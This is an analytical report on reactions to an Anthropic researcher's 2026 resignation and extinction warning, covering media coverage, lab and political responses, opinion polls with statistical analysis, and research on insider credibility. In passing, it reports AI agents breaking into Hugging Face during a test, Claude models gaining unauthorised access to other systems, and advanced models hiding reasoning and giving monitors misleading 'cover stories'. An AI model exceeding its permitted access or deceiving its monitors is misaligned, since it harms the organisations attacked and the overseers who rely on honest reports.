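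Eleven reports cannot represent all the coverage, and some of the omissions are excusable. A journalist writing early on 9 September could not have quoted interviews that Coxon had not yet given. But RMF24 left out "earnest" even though it drew on the *Journal*'s article, and 凤凰网 published on 12 September, after both the Axios and CNN interviews.

A few headlines were inaccurate, not just incomplete. Insider.gr's headline says that AI *will* kill all humans. Hubinger, whose warning the article reports, had written that it *could*, and Insider.gr translated him correctly in the text. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in the headline of an interview in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He rejects the word, correctly by its usual definition, because he was not revealing company secrets, only saying in public what researchers say to each other.

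Some writers also treated two different deadlines as one. Coxon's sentence was about the end of this decade, while Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Axios opened its morning article by saying that all three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and paddo's summary applied "this decade" to Hubinger's figure.

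The difference is considerable. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would imply this chance over the 4.3 years to the end of 2030:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044, or about 4%

Hubinger put the risk at more than 10%, and he may not think it is spread evenly over time. But if it is, moving his deadline forward to 2030 without changing the number more than doubles the implied risk.

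### What his colleagues replied

Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that his concern was future systems able to improve themselves.

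Hubinger's admission about the plan may be the most informative statement in the episode. He leads the work he was describing and still had his job, so his knowledge was current. His 10% figure is only a personal estimate.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years. He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first (Common Dreams, *'This Is an Emergency': Congressional Inaction in Spotlight After Existential Warnings*). The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that many staff "desperately want to slow down". He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, though testing that would require a survey of lab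 staff.

Former AI lab staff also supported Coxon. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that Coxon was right about what many researchers believe, and that his own "day job" had been thinking about how to prevent it. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg describes him as an Anthropic safety researcher, but Benton had left the company in late August for METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems are becoming dangerous. Benton was a former colleague of Coxon's and had competed alongside him in Britain's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

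These replies confirm that the belief Coxon described exists at Anthropic and existed at Google DeepMind. They are much weaker evidence of how common it is, because Hubinger, Marks, Turner and Benton all worked on safety, whereas Coxon was talking about the people building AI in general, including those in pretraining.

### How the companies responded

Anthropic did not immediately comment. On 10 September, a spokesperson said the company would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases, according to *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

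Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Mint's *'World has to work together...': Anthropic CEO Amodei backs ex-employee’s warning* reports that he also said Coxon had been criticising the whole industry, not Anthropic. That is half true, because Coxon told WIRED that he considered Anthropic the most responsible lab, but his first post said that neither company was acting responsibly.

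Amodei had also published a plan to "pace the frontier". Outside evaluators would work inside the labs and check models from the early stages of training. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian ones. He warned that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology. Coxon had said that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people. The two men mostly agree about the danger but disagree about whether Anthropic should keep building without these agreements in place.

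Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was open to slowing development. He later agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development and said OpenAI was considering giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Newsbricks' *Anthropic CEO backs AI safety, urges industry to slow down*. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

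The leaders of rival labs had begun moving towards a slowdown before Coxon resigned, though he may well have hurried them along. The *Journal*'s profile says that he "lit a match" and that within days they agreed it was time to slow down. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both signed the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as had Coxon himself. Pachocki had also called for a coordinated slowdown on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned.

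On 9 September, Anthropic also published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. This timing too looks like a coincidence. Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea* reports that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar cases, which would almost certainly have taken more than a day.

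### How politicians responded

On 9 September, Republican Senator Ted Cruz said on the talk show *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Democratic Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing an existing bill on an AI kill switch. Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI while the House was in recess. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On 11 September, Axios ran a report by Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

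Coxon's post clearly prompted many of these statements. It is much harder to find a decision that it caused.

| Event | Connection with Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|
| Cruz and Lieu call for legislation | Direct, since both cited his posts |
| Amodei says that he mostly agrees | Direct, since Cooper asked him about Coxon |
| Labs' leaders back a slower pace | Possibly faster because of him, but under way since July |
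| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | Dates from the week before |
| John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's Senate bill on AI safety | Already in preparation in July |
| California enacts an AI law on 9 September | Followed in time only |

The *Journal* wrote that Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill the previous week, while Sanders said on 9 September that he would do so "soon". Either way, they had planned it before Coxon resigned. California's legislature could not have written and passed a law in one day either. But Reuters reported that Thune and Klobuchar came under more pressure to finish their bill.

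President Donald Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but was worried about what would happen if the United States did not win the AI race. China dismissed the American executives' warnings as "fearmongering". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported on 5 October that Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, had also criticised Amodei, accusing him of an "alarmist approach" and calling his comments "panic-inducing". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

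## September to December 2026: whether public opinion moved

In the two months after Coxon resigned, pollsters published several surveys in which large numbers of people said they feared what AI might do to humanity. They had asked only a few of these questions before September, and the answers to those had hardly changed, so the surveys are weak evidence that Coxon and the other insiders had frightened the public.

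### What the autumn polls found

In a Public First poll for Politico taken within a week of the resignation, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters held this view, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. According to The Blaze, 17% of both groups thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

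Ipsos, which polls for the news agency Reuters, finished a survey on 20 September, and the Straits Times reported the results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. Late that month, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

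Two more American polls followed in October. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports one from the AP-NORC Center, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one that Ipsos ran for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports the newest poll, which is Russian.

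| Pollster | When | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | The risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | Published 18 September | 2,051 US adults | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry about it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
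| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | Future AI systems threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September | 1,000 US registered voters | Human control over superintelligent AI | 61% expect little or none |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | US adults | The risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | 33% high |
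| Reuters/Ipsos | October | US voters | AI getting out of control and risking humanity's future | 62% agree |
| Naked Science/Russian Field | 3–6 November | 1,800 Russian adults | Fears that AI will escape human control | 59% justified |

As in 2023, much of the spread between 33% and 73% comes from the wording, because people more readily choose "somewhat concerned" than "high risk".

Extinction also came last among the five dangers that The Pulse of NH lists from the ABC News poll. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%). In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, which Coxon and most of the other insiders had mainly warned about.

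The Russian result is interesting because Russians had no midterm elections and were presumably less exposed to the American argument about AI. Their answers still look similar to those of American voters, although the age pattern is the reverse of the one YouGov found in the United States in 2023. Among Russians aged 60 and over, 68% thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. (Komsomolskaya Pravda says "more than 60%" overall, but its own figures of 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather" justified add up to 59%.)

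### Why a high figure is not a rise

Quinnipiac introduced its 73% with the words "Following recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The warnings did come first, but Quinnipiac's March report had no figure on human survival, so the 73% could be a rise of 20 points, no change, or a fall. In the summer of 2023, when far fewer people had heard of any lab employee, 76% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI could threaten the human race.

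An earlier figure from a different pollster is a poor baseline, because the pollsters found their respondents in different ways and asked them different questions. The apparent direction of change also depends on which polls are compared. Fear appears to have grown between June, when 27% of voters told The Argument that extinction by AI was likely, and October, when 33% of adults told ABC News that the risk was high. But concern appears to have fallen between May, when 71% of Americans told YouGov and *The Economist* that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and October, when AP-NORC got 64%.

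Polls on support for a pause are even easier to misread. YouGov found 57% to 61% in favour of a six-month pause in April 2023, and Politico found 48% in favour of a pause in September 2026. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that three years of warnings reduced support, because the questions differed. Politico's pause had no stated end, and respondents could choose instead to continue development for the sake of AI's benefits, which 31% did.

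Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών* reports that, in Chapman University's annual survey, AI had entered Americans' top ten fears for the first time. AI's harm to politics came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, and its harm to the economy came seventh. These results can't reflect the autumn's news, because the interviews took place from 7 to 21 April, five months before Coxon resigned. It was also the first year in which the researchers included specific questions about AI, so it could hardly have made the top ten earlier.

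To detect a change, a pollster has to ask the same question of the same kind of people before and after.

### The question Reuters/Ipsos had asked before

In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. An earlier poll, Ipsos (2025), asked 4,446 adults between 13 and 18 August 2025 whether they agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind". In that poll, 58% agreed (24% strongly and 34% somewhat), 20% disagreed and 20% did not know.

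That looks like a rise of four points, but the August figure covers all adults and the October figure covers only voters. The published tables for August have no column for voters. They do show that 75% of the sample were registered to vote, which makes it possible to work out roughly what voters must have thought:

0.75 × (share of registered voters who agreed) + 0.25 × (share of everyone else who agreed) = 58%

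If 62% of registered voters already agreed in August 2025, then 46% of the others must have agreed, since 0.75 × 62 + 0.25 × 46 = 58. In that case, voters' opinions did not change.

The tables by party suggest that 46% might be plausible. Agreement was 65% among Democrats, 58% among Republicans and 57% among independents, so the remaining respondents, about one in nine, must have pulled the average down. The average implies that only about four in ten of them agreed. Most of them were not registered, and people who take little interest in politics may have been more likely to answer "don't know".

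A more cautious method is to assume that registered and unregistered people within each of these groups gave the same answers. The figure for voters in August 2025 would then have been about 59%, so the true rise was probably between zero and three points, before allowing for sampling error.

The samples seem comparable in other respects. The August 2025 survey used KnowledgePanel, which Ipsos recruits by probability sampling, and Ipsos (2026) used the same panel for a Reuters poll of 4,531 adults in June 2026. The margin of error for registered voters in the June poll was 1.7 points. If the October poll was about as large, the margin on the change from August 2025 would be roughly 2.5 points. A three-point rise, the largest in the range above, would then barely exceed what chance could produce, and would not exceed it if the October sample was smaller.

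Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported on a poll from the month Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) adds that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, among 4,415 adults. The wording may have been slightly different, since Reuters describes a danger to civilisation as well as to humanity. Still, 61% in 2023, 58% in 2025 and 62% of voters in 2026 do not suggest that insiders were steadily winning the public over.

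This evidence has two limits. People could have moved from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", which would matter politically but wouldn't change the total. The two most recent readings are also 14 months apart, so opinion could have moved one way before September and the other way afterwards.

Other surveys suggest that public opinion was drifting towards pessimism before September. RMG Research asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. Napolitan News Service (2026) gives 48% good and 28% bad in July 2025, and 39% for each in March 2026. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so the nine-point fall in "good" is about twice the margin of error on the change and was almost certainly real. Gallup also found attitudes becoming more negative, which Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported in July. If voters did become slightly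 more fearful for humanity between August 2025 and October 2026, much of the change could have come before anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

### Three points between August and September

Another Reuters/Ipsos question was asked with a much shorter gap between polls. In September, 39% of adults said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times reported that this was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March.

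The margin of error on a difference between two separate polls is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂ )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. Suppose August's had the same number, which is close to the 1,271 adults whom Ipsos (2026) interviewed for its regular political poll in May. Then:

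margin = 1.96 × √( 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 ) ≈ 0.038

The three-point rise is smaller than this 3.8-point margin. The true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. If opinion had not moved, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time.

Increasing the August sample to 4,500 people would reduce the margin of error only to 3.0 points, because most of the error would still come from the September poll. Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each month to bring the margin down to three points, and more to be confident of detecting such a small rise. Weighting makes all these margins slightly wider, and because of rounding, the rise itself could be anywhere between two and four points.

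The September reading was the highest since March, but this is weak evidence that opinion changed. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question every month, September was the seventh reading, and with no real change it would have a one in seven chance of being the highest.

| Question | Pollster | Before September 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could risk humanity's future | Reuters/Ipsos | 58% of adults (August 2025), probably 59–62% of voters | 62% of voters |
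| AI is having a negative effect on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |

Quinnipiac's figure fell by two points during the month when warnings were most prominent so far, a change that is also well within what chance could produce. Only the first question in the table is about an existential threat. Someone could easily come to believe that AI might kill everyone without changing their mind about whether it is useful for tasks such as writing emails.

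The warnings may still have had some effect. As with YouGov's 2023 and 2026 polls, a rise of two or three points could have gone unnoticed, but a 10-point rise could not.

### What else could have moved opinion

Even if a larger poll had found a clear rise, Coxon would have been only one of several possible causes.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, which later investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The attack is probably the strongest rival explanation, because even people who distrust predictions about superintelligence could see that AI agents had done something their makers did not intend. It also fits the ABC News poll, in which hacking was the risk that most people rated as high.

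But the August Reuters/Ipsos poll came after the attack, so the 36% should already reflect the first news of it. The incident could explain a rise in September only if people learned of it late or learned something new. They may have, since the newspaper that carried Anadolu Agency's report on 16 September was also reporting that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. The comparison with August 2025 doesn't have this problem, because the whole incident happened between the two polls.

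It may be impossible to separate the incident's effect on public opinion from that of the warnings, because Coxon cited the break-in as evidence. Someone who was alarmed after hearing him on CNN may have been persuaded by the story about the agents, by Coxon himself, or by both.

The companies' own calls for a slowdown may also have moved public opinion. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of these calls. The calls are striking because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from going faster, and more people may have noticed them than could name Coxon. But if Coxon led the executives to speak sooner, some of the effect of their statements would indirectly be his.

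Job fears could raise the share of people who think AI is bad for society without making anyone more afraid of extinction. These fears were widespread well before September 2026. In August 2025, 71% of Ipsos' respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) found in June that 53% feared AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work, with little difference by age, gender or education.

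Finally, candidates in the 3 November election had reason to talk about data centres. The centres' noise annoyed people living nearby, and about two-thirds of Americans did not want more of them, according to the ABC News poll. A campaign can also move the two parties' supporters in opposite directions without changing the overall result. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured some Republicans and alarmed some Democrats.

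The polls weakly suggest that the parties moved apart. In August 2025, Democrats were seven points more likely than Republicans to agree that AI could risk humanity's future. In October 2026, they were 16 points more likely to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%). But "high risk" is a stricter test than "could", and the gap between the parties may always have been wider among people who are very worried. Party results for a repeated question would be needed to tell whether the gap really grew.

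Pollsters could do better by going back to the same people. Ipsos draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could put the August 2025 question again to those who answered it then, and ask whether they had seen an interview with a former lab employee. It could then calculate:

estimated effect = change among people who saw an interview − change among people who did not

Suppose agreement rose from 58% to 66% among people who had seen an interview with former AI lab staff, and from 58% to 61% among those who had not. The three-point rise in both groups could be due to the break-in, jobs or the election. The other five points might be due to the interviews, although people who watch long interviews about AI could have been growing more worried anyway. This comparison would still be much better evidence of the interviews' influence than another poll showing that most Americans are concerned.

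### Attention, regulation and politicians

Even if a warning doesn't change what people believe, it could make them care more about a danger they already believe in, strengthen their demand for regulation, or influence politicians directly.

The public was paying attention if 69% followed the news about a slowdown, but it is less clear whether AI became a leading political issue. The Argument's finding that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues dates from June. Gallup's September poll, in which 1% named computers or technology as the top problem, may include interviews from before Coxon resigned. Just before the midterms, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could affect the result, but the survey she was describing covered voters' opinions of superintelligent AI, not whether the issue would change their vote.

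Different question wording can make AI look much more important to the public. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). That survey was also from June, so its high figure can't reflect anything that happened in September.

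Support for AI regulation was very high in the autumn. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When asked to choose, 73% preferred safe and responsible development and 23% preferred keeping the American lead.

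But support for regulation had been high for at least a year. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 70% opposed fewer restrictions on how companies develop and use it. When Fox News (2026) polled voters in May, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. With support already that high, there was little room for the warnings to increase it. They could have made people want stricter rules, but the autumn polls are unclear on this. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 48% chose a pause in Politico's. CBS News summed up its results as Americans wanting to slow AI down without stopping it.

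The clearest change was among politicians. Members of Congress from both parties quoted Coxon within a day or two. At the end of September, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, although he had dismissed the danger. According to The Pulse of NH, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Because the meeting was with executives, their own calls for a slowdown are a more likely reason for it than a junior researcher's resignation, though neither can be ruled out.

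Politicians could respond this quickly without any shift in public opinion because two-thirds of the country already supported regulating AI in August 2025. Senators who agreed had little reason to hurry then, but by September 2026 journalists were asking about it every day. Politicians also hear these warnings themselves, and a few hundred people in Washington can change their minds without affecting a national poll.

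So far this has led mostly to discussion. The House was in recess until November, and Mousicos noted on 30 October that Congress had passed no federal AI law. Self-policing also differs from what most respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted, which was for federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

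## How the credibility and incentives of insiders are judged

People often judge a warning by how credible they find the person giving it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s.

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports an experiment in which Yale students read four articles, on allergy drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The researchers kept the text the same and changed only the name at the end. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it was from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Beforehand, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

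The source named on an article had almost no effect on how much the students learned. They got 84% of the factual questions right after reading a trusted source and about 82% after a distrusted one. But trusted sources changed their opinions much more. Hovland and Weiss counted how often a student's opinion moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted the times it moved away. The net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

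Four weeks later they tested the students again, and the gap had disappeared. The net change since before the reading was now about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer thought of who had made them, so distrust stopped reducing the arguments' effect. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. Later researchers had trouble reproducing it, but a 2004 review cited in the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* found that it occurs under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about a message as they hear it.

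If AI warnings work the same way, a speaker's reputation might matter a lot right after an interview and much less a month later. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people always think of a speaker and a position together. Someone who remembers the 70% figure may well also remember that it came from Daniel Kokotajlo.

The main results come from only 61 students, and the experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so it is unclear whether Oppenheimer's name helped or *Pravda*'s hurt. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment with extinction warnings.

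The students' existing opinions mattered about as much as the source did. Those who already agreed with an article from a trusted source thought the facts justified its conclusion 72% of the time. This fell to 50% among students who had disagreed or been unsure, and to 51% among those who agreed but distrusted the source. Dana already gives extinction a 5% chance, so she will probably find a former lab researcher more reasonable than her neighbour will if he thinks the idea is science fiction.

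### Two reasons to distrust a speaker

Even a disreputable speaker can persuade people by arguing against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion*. Listeners could hardly attribute his opinion to self-interest.

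In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two suspicions that listeners may have. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their study. Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Quick changes could put the company in financial trouble, and slow ones could permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

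Some participants learned that the candidate had past ties to environmental interests. They thought he was sincere but had a one-sided understanding of the problem, which the psychologists called a knowledge bias. Others learned that he was speaking to environmentalists and to businesspeople who depended on tourism. They thought he was insincere and suspected him of telling the audience what it wanted to hear, which is called a reporting bias. Either suspicion made him less persuasive than a candidate whose speech went against his background or his audience.

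People may suspect that an AI safety researcher who has spent years among worried colleagues honestly believes something he has heard only one side of, and that a chief executive talking to investors doesn't believe what he is saying.

These effects do not always occur. Wood cites a 1968 study in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. She also predicted that arguing against expectations would not help a speaker whose position was very far from the listener's, because the listener would look for some other explanation. Someone who finds extinction by AI absurd may conclude that a researcher who gave up his shares is merely naive.

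### Whom Americans trust on AI

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of American adults had "not so much" trust (29%) or none at all (45%) in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. This distrust does not stop people from worrying, since 73% in the same poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Some of them may distrust the leaders because those leaders are building something they themselves call dangerous.

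A year earlier, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, reported whom 2,000 American adults trusted for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities and international bodies were the most trusted, and researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were also relatively trusted. One in five people trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. The people most inclined to accept a warning may therefore be rather hard for anyone to reassure.

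Respondents considered lists of AI's benefits and risks, including extinction, before answering this question, and doing so could have lowered their trust in companies. Still, the ranking suggests that a researcher who leaves a lab for a non-profit may gain credibility without learning anything new, just by moving to a more trusted type of employer.

Being a scientist does not guarantee trust either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness on a five-point scale and climate scientists scored 3.62, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. This is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which people compared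 university researchers with other sources of advice on AI, not with other scientists.

People held this low opinion mainly because they believed AI science causes unintended consequences. Most insiders warn of the same thing, so people who distrust AI scientists for this reason might readily believe one who admits the risk. Political ideology explained only 2–7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. At least until 2025, then, Americans of both parties judged AI researchers in much the same way.

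### What the person could see

A listener who wants to judge an insider well could start by asking what that person was in a position to observe.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading "cover story". Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

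People who run such tests can see the problem for themselves, but few outsiders can. Mills, however, describes her more than two dozen sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of the people she spoke to worked outside the two companies. Someone can know a debate well without having seen any test results, so readers cannot tell how many of her sources watched a model misbehave and how many heard about it from a colleague.

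An insider's credibility depends on more than seniority. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. A chief executive knows about more projects than any engineer, but probably knows most of them through summaries. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, was well placed to see how fast models were improving but less able to judge whether the safety teams were keeping up.

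### What the person gains or loses

Coxon resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested in early November. The company went public on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills does not say how many shares Coxon gave up, so their value is unclear.

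Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, which in principle gave him a reason to damage its rival, Anthropic. But he accused both companies, and a general slowdown would probably make his shares less valuable. His posts may also have delayed OpenAI's public offering, his best chance to sell them. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that soon after the posts, Sam Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes leaves open whether Coxon contributed to this or OpenAI had planned to wait anyway.

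Money therefore gives little reason to doubt that Coxon means what he says. This addresses the suspicion of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias. People have given up fortunes for false beliefs, and Coxon could be sincere and still overestimate the danger. The same goes for Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign the exit papers. A departing researcher may also have non-financial incentives, such as fame or the admiration of friends who share his fears.

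Mills contrasted Coxon with other researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". She was guessing about the stock, but even if she was right, vesting would not make these researchers less believable. A former employee who still holds shares loses money if a warning damages the company, whereas Coxon has no Anthropic shares left to lose.

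What former staff do after leaving a lab can create stronger incentives. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Dario Amodei and other OpenAI executives left after disagreements over the company's direction and approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, after leaving OpenAI. Founders of rival labs benefit when customers and recruits think their former employer is careless. They may also have founded those labs because they sincerely believed it was, and the incentive does not help an outsider tell whether they did.

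Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, started an investment fund based on his expectations of rapid AI progress. He profits if other investors adopt his view after he has bought. But unlike most commentators, he loses money if he is wrong.

Former staff who write newsletters or work for non-profits depend on readers and donors, many of whom take the danger seriously, so it would be awkward for them to announce that they had stopped worrying. They may also have an incentive to go easy on Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the only funders of AI safety work, and people in the field avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit in this field, so it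 has a stake in who funds the work.

| Speaker | Main financial interest | What it would tempt them to say |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Equity in OpenAI | OpenAI is safe and should carry on |
| Former employee with vested shares | The old employer's value | Nothing that would alarm investors |
| Founder of a rival lab | The new lab's value | The old employer is careless and we are not |
| Full-time commentator | Readers or donors | The danger is as great as ever |
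| Current employee | Salary and unvested shares | Nothing critical in public |

People whose claims serve their own interests could still be right, but a listener needs more evidence from them than from someone in Coxon's position.

### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

A company that sells AI can benefit from warning that its technology may one day overpower humanity. In doing so, it also tells investors that the technology will be more powerful than anything else they could invest in, and it appeals to talented researchers who want to work somewhere responsible. Politicians may ask the company to help write the rules, and it can support ones that its large legal department can handle but a small competitor can't. Its leaders might sincerely believe in the danger and still mention it more often because doing so helps the business.

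Critics who see extinction talk as marketing found plenty of material in Anthropic's flotation. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety said in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition in signing the statement. Its newsletter later said that the center had led the effort and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

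In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the signatories, said that Anthropic's leaders warned in public that recursive self-improvement could lead to human extinction, but boasted to prospective investors that it was their "competitive advantage". Mint reports that the company's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. In February 2026 Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures. The warnings did not deter investors, who bought more than $81 billion of shares in the largest initial offering ever.

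The charge about regulation is harder to assess. According to Mint, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If so, the company was not simply exaggerating the danger to get the strictest possible rules. It could have wanted rules strict enough to burden smaller rivals without slowing its own work, but showing this would require comparing the changes it asked for with their likely effects on each company.

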